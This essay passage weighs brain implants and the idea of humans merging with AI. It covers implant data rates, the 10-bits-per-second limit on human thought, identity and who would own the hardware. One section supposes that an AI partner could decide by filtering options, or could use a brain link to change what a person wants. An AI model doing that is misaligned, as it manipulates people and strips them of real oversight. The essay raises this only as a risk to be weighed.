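| Speech implant of 2023 | Speaking | 62 words per minute | 160 |
| Brainfingers | Moving a cursor | 0.3–0.5 bits per second | 5–6 with a mouse |

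The figure of 120 is for an advanced typist, and 160 is the recommended speed for a spoken presentation. Brainfingers is a headband that requires no surgery, and its low speed in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* shows why companies develop implants that require opening the skull. The two rates for a mouse differ, probably because the tests set different tasks, so the bit rates are only roughly comparable.

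Progress has been substantial but slower than Musk predicted. In 2017 the best of three participants in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. After the second Neuralink operation, Musk expected to beat the record "by orders of magnitude" in the following years. The best rate in Neuralink's January figures is about three times the Stanford rate.

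Faster hardware exists. Paradromics reports that its implant transferred more than 200 bits per second, with a delay of 56 milliseconds, in tests over ten months. This figure measures the device's performance, not how fast a patient can communicate with it. Paradromics (2026) presented the benchmark on a poster while its clinical study was still awaiting regulatory approval.

### Writing to it, and staying there

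Some implants send signals into the nervous system, though none of those described here transmits thoughts or facts. They have worked best where the signal is simple or the nerves can process it themselves. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, let many deaf people follow speech. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites implants that detect and interrupt epileptic seizures, and an experiment in which artificial touch signals helped a person control a robotic arm. Vision is harder to restore. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient remained legally blind. Neuralink's Blindsight device, which is meant to send images directly to the brain, was awaiting approval in January, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. Musk expects its resolution to be low at first.

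The first Neuralink patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024, so the company has less than three years of experience with long-term use. About a month after the operation, most of the threads had come loose. Arbaugh said the company told him that only about 15% had stayed in place, and that his brain moved up to three times as much as it had expected. Investor.bg's *Neuralink получи зелена светлина да имплантира чипа си във втори пациент*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Neuralink planned to address the problem by inserting threads eight millimetres deep instead of three to five. New software restored much of the function Arbaugh had lost.

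Neuralink says that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after its corrections, and that the device has caused no serious harm. This is encouraging for patients with few alternatives. A healthy person who wanted an implant for life would need records covering a much longer period, preferably from someone other than the manufacturer.

Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out that every thread also displaces brain tissue, which makes it hard to keep adding threads. The patent describes an alternative in which technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes could then record the new neurons' activity, and light could stimulate them. The patent does not show that this method works, though.

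Kurzweil's nanobots would not use threads. Researchers are studying tiny devices that carry drugs to particular parts of the body, but Mediafax rightly calls the rest of his sequence predictions, not demonstrated abilities. A nanobot in the brain would have to pass through vessels less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide without blocking them, then detect and trigger the signals of particular neurons. It would also need a power source and a way to exchange data with a computer outside the skull. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a nanobot that does all this in an animal or a person. The forecast therefore rests mainly on Kurzweil's general law of acceleration, and his forecasting record outside computing is poor.

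The scale is also daunting. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 100 million neurons if the brain has 100 billion. If the number of electrodes doubled every year, an implant would have about 540 million by 2045, or roughly one for every 200 neurons. A useful link to the cortex may not need contact with every neuron, but nobody knows how many it needs.

### Restoring an ability and adding one

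Before his operation, Arbaugh controlled a computer with a stick in his mouth. Afterwards he could play chess and video games by intending to move the cursor, and Tesla Mag reports that he has resumed his studies, in neuroscience. Another participant uses the implant for up to 17 hours a day, and a third has fed himself by steering a robotic arm.

Arbaugh's implant translates his intended movements into cursor movements. If he consults an AI system, he reads the answer on a screen like everybody else. The implant therefore doesn't match Vance's description in *The Merge*, which says that while other people talk to AI through chat windows, Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain".

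For a healthy person, these implants would at best match a computer mouse and type about a third as fast as a good typist. They show that a computer can replace a damaged path between the brain and the hand. To enhance a healthy person, an implant would have to carry more information than the hand does, and the brain would need to have more information to send.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, doubt that it does. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist, for example, types about 10 characters a second. A reader could often guess the next letter of English text, so each character carries only about one bit, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard the fingers strike the keys does not count, because it does not change the text.

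The fingers might be the slow part, so Zheng and Meister also look at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In one contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a record holder needed 5.5 seconds to memorise one, which is about 12 bits per second. Another champion memorised a shuffled deck of cards at 18 bits per second. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits per second, so almost none of that information affects what a person does.

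"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the term "the Musk illusion" for the impression that human thought is much faster than about 10 bits per second. A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and this feels like being able to do them all at once. The paper predicts that even with an implant, Elon Musk's brain would communicate at about 10 bits per second, and a telephone is fast enough for that.

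*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the exact figure contested and puts the rate of conscious, step-by-step thinking at tens of bits per second. Zheng and Meister's own table lists rates from 5 to 50. Part of the difference comes from what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second if one counts sounds, but 13 if one counts words. The difference hardly matters for merging, because the Paradromics device could already carry four times as much information as a person would produce even at 50 bits per second.

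Other replies concern what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, found the argument "airtight" for conscious tasks but expects much higher rates if unconscious control such as walking is included, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Matt Angle of Paradromics roughly calculates that if a body has 14 main groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, and updates them ten times a second, describing its posture takes about 465 bits per second.

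Angle's main objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* is that people want experiences as well as decisions. A computer could describe the Grand Canyon to a blind person in a few words, but that would not be like seeing it. Angle also explains why a device may need to record far more than it sends. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the plate contains only a few characters. Angle sells such devices, but both points are sound. They justify better implants for people who have lost sight or movement, but do not show that a healthy person would think faster with one.

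Jiang notes that all the measurements come from people who act through ordinary bodies, so a faster stream of inner plans might still exist. But he doubts that a BCI could simply transmit it. The brain prepares many words that a person never decides to say, and a device that sent them all would not be expressing that person's thoughts. The person still has to choose among them and confirm the choice, and this becomes the slow part as electrodes improve.

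Writing knowledge into the brain would be a more valuable change, because people learn slowly. Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than four gigabytes. Jiang thinks brain stimulation may speed up learning but sees little hope of instant skills. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her muscles and years of correcting errors, so her brain activity would not fit another person's body. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain, and nobody has shown how it would.

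An implant might also let people pursue several lines of thought at once. Markus Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't already do this. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador suspects that neural engineering may never get past the speed limit. Nobody knows what causes the limit, so he could be wrong, but engineers also have no obvious place to start.

### What the person would still contribute

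Kurzweil's plan would avoid the brain's speed limit by doing the additional thinking in computers connected to the cortex. People might come to regard these computers as part of the self, rather than as a very fast assistant, if they worked as smoothly as the visual system. The visual system also does an enormous amount of work unconsciously and passes on only a small result, and people do not think of it as an assistant.

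The difficulty with merging is that the artificial part can keep improving and the brain can't. Suppose each does half of the thinking at first, and the artificial part doubles in power every year. After ten years, the brain does about a thousandth of the thinking, and after 20 years about a millionth. If every step still has to pass through the brain, the brain limits the speed, as it would in any other partnership between a person and an AI. Otherwise, removing the brain would make almost no difference to what the merged mind can do.

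The brain might still supply the aims. Choosing aims takes few bits, and a veto takes only one, so 10 bits per second would be plenty. This is the most promising form of the continued say over superintelligence that Musk and Altman want. But the person has to know which way to decide. If the artificial part works through a million options and presents three, it has made most of the decision. The person in the merged mind then has the same problem as a manager who approves research that only the AI understands.

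A fast connection doesn't solve this problem, and one that can write to the brain may make it worse, because a superintelligent system with different aims could use it to change what the person wants. Merging would therefore be safe only if the artificial part already shared the person's aims. If developers knew how to build such a part, people would have much less reason to merge for protection.

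### Whether it would still be you

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person would survive radical enhancement. Microchips might not support consciousness, in which case the enhanced brain would behave normally without anyone experiencing anything. In a passage quoted by Fortune, she argues that even if chips can be conscious, after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". People who enhance themselves might therefore end their lives without knowing it.

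In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that a person could survive having their brain gradually replaced with artificial parts. If a surgeon replaced a small part of the brain with a device that did the same job, the patient would still be the same person, just as someone with a cochlear implant is. Surgeons could repeat this until nothing biological was left. If no single operation ended the patient's life, Kurzweil reasons, the patient must have survived them all. The body constantly replaces its own material anyway, so he thinks a person is a lasting pattern rather than a particular collection of matter.

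The argument makes it hard to name a moment at which the person dies, but that doesn't prove survival. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet after enough removals there is no heap. The reply also covers only replacement, where each new part does what the old one did. Schneider worries about enhancement, which deliberately changes the pattern, and a mind a million times as powerful is a very different pattern by Kurzweil's own standard.

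People survive large changes. A woman of 50 has little in common with the girl she was at five, but few people would say the girl died. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, character and intention, and that these connections come in degrees. On that view, a slow merger that kept a person's memories and concerns would preserve much of what matters, while a sudden millionfold expansion of intelligence might preserve very little.

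No outside test could show whether an enhanced person was still you. That person would remember your childhood and insist on being you, whether or not Schneider is right. A digital copy would do the same even while you were still alive, which is a good reason not to rely on copying as a way to survive. With gradual enhancement, there would be no separate original to compare with the enhanced person, so people would have to decide whether to accept the risk of not surviving without ever finding out how great it was.

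### Who would merge

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the technology industry, objects to the aim itself. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would not age, and could share memories at will. Torres argues that they would be a new species, "digital posthumans", rather than people who had survived. If so, Altman's merge could lead to much the same result it is supposed to prevent, the disappearance of biological humanity.

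This criticism applies mainly to uploading. A paralysed person who controls a cursor remains as human as anybody else, and it is unclear at what point between controlling a cursor and being uploaded a new species would begin. Biological humanity would also not disappear if only some people merged. But those who refused might face the same pressure as a company that insists on human judgement while its competitors do not. Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people", not to replace them, and Torres finds this hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier statements.

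Torres also asks who would own the computers that ran such minds, and is certain that the industry's billionaires would keep everyone else out. This is a guess about their motives, and companies usually earn more by selling a technology widely. Kurzweil expects falling prices to spread this technology as they spread mobile phones.

Even if everyone can afford to merge, who owns the machines still matters. Zheng and Meister note that the main companies behind retinal implants have gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Those patients lost support for a device that had given them a little vision. Someone who did most of their thinking on a company's computers could lose most of their mind if the company closed, or have to pay whatever the company asked to keep it.
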